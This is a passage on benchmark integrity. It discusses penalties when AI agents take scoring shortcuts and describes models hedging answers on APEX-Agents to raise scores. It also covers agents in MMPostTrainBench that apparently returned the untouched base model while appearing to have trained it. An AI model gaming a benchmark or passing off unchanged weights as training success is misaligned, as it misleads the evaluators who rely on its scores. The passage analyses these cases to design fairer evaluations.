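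Excluding only the flagged runs is a poor deterrent. Those runs drop out of the average, so a candidate who takes the shortcut in every run still averages 79 as long as one goes undetected. With three runs and a 50% chance of detection for each, that happens seven times out of eight. Excluding all of a candidate's runs after one flag deters the shortcut far more effectively, but a single mistaken flag then removes all of that candidate's results.

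Publishing both the raw and adjusted scores has the same effect as a reset for anyone who ranks by the adjusted score, though the candidate can still advertise the raw one. It lets readers check the organiser's decision and, if the table also lists which runs the audit covered and flagged, recalculate the averages under another rule. For most research benchmarks this is the best choice, with the lower of the raw and base scores as the adjusted score. When the score is a reward for training an agent, there are no readers to take a flag into account, so a score of zero makes more sense if false flags are rare.

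Sometimes the right response is to repair the benchmark. When several candidates exploit the same weakness, as on JointAVBench, penalizing them does not stop later candidates from exploiting it too. Mercor (2026), the company behind the APEX-Agents benchmark of professional work, found in July that models were raising their scores by hedging their answers. It removed scores from the leaderboard and then changed the benchmark so that noncommittal answers no longer earn credit.

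### When the candidate submits the frozen model openly

An agent's best option can be to return the supplied model unchanged. In MMPostTrainBench, when each agent's scores are averaged on each benchmark, 52% of those averages are below the base model's score. Across all eight benchmarks, the base model averages 43.7%, which is higher than three of the six agents.

Liu and colleagues also built a research procedure that starts with the base model as its best candidate and replaces it only after a confirmed improvement on development data. They tested it on four benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.8, it raised the score by up to 7.75 points, from 31.86% to 39.61%, but 39.61% is exactly the base model's score. Claude Opus 4.8 also matched the base model's score to two decimals on two of the other three benchmarks. The procedure most likely returned the untouched model in all three cases, and comparing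 hashes would confirm this. Avoiding a worse submission is useful, but these three results are not evidence of successful training. The fourth result, on image questions, was 1.8 points above the base model's score.

An organiser should let candidates declare that they did not change the model, label the submission "weights unchanged" and give it the base score without a flag. An agent whose training has failed can then say so and receive the same score as a detected shortcut does under the reset rule. If the declaration is false, the organiser can treat the submission like any other violation.

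If the rules allow wrappers, a submission that puts a frozen model in a better wrapper deserves full credit. In the invented crossing test, a candidate who submitted the original weights with the new wrapper would score 78%, having found nearly all of the improvement. If the task was meant to measure training, the organiser should still publish the result, and use 78% instead of 41% as the frozen-model control for every later submission.
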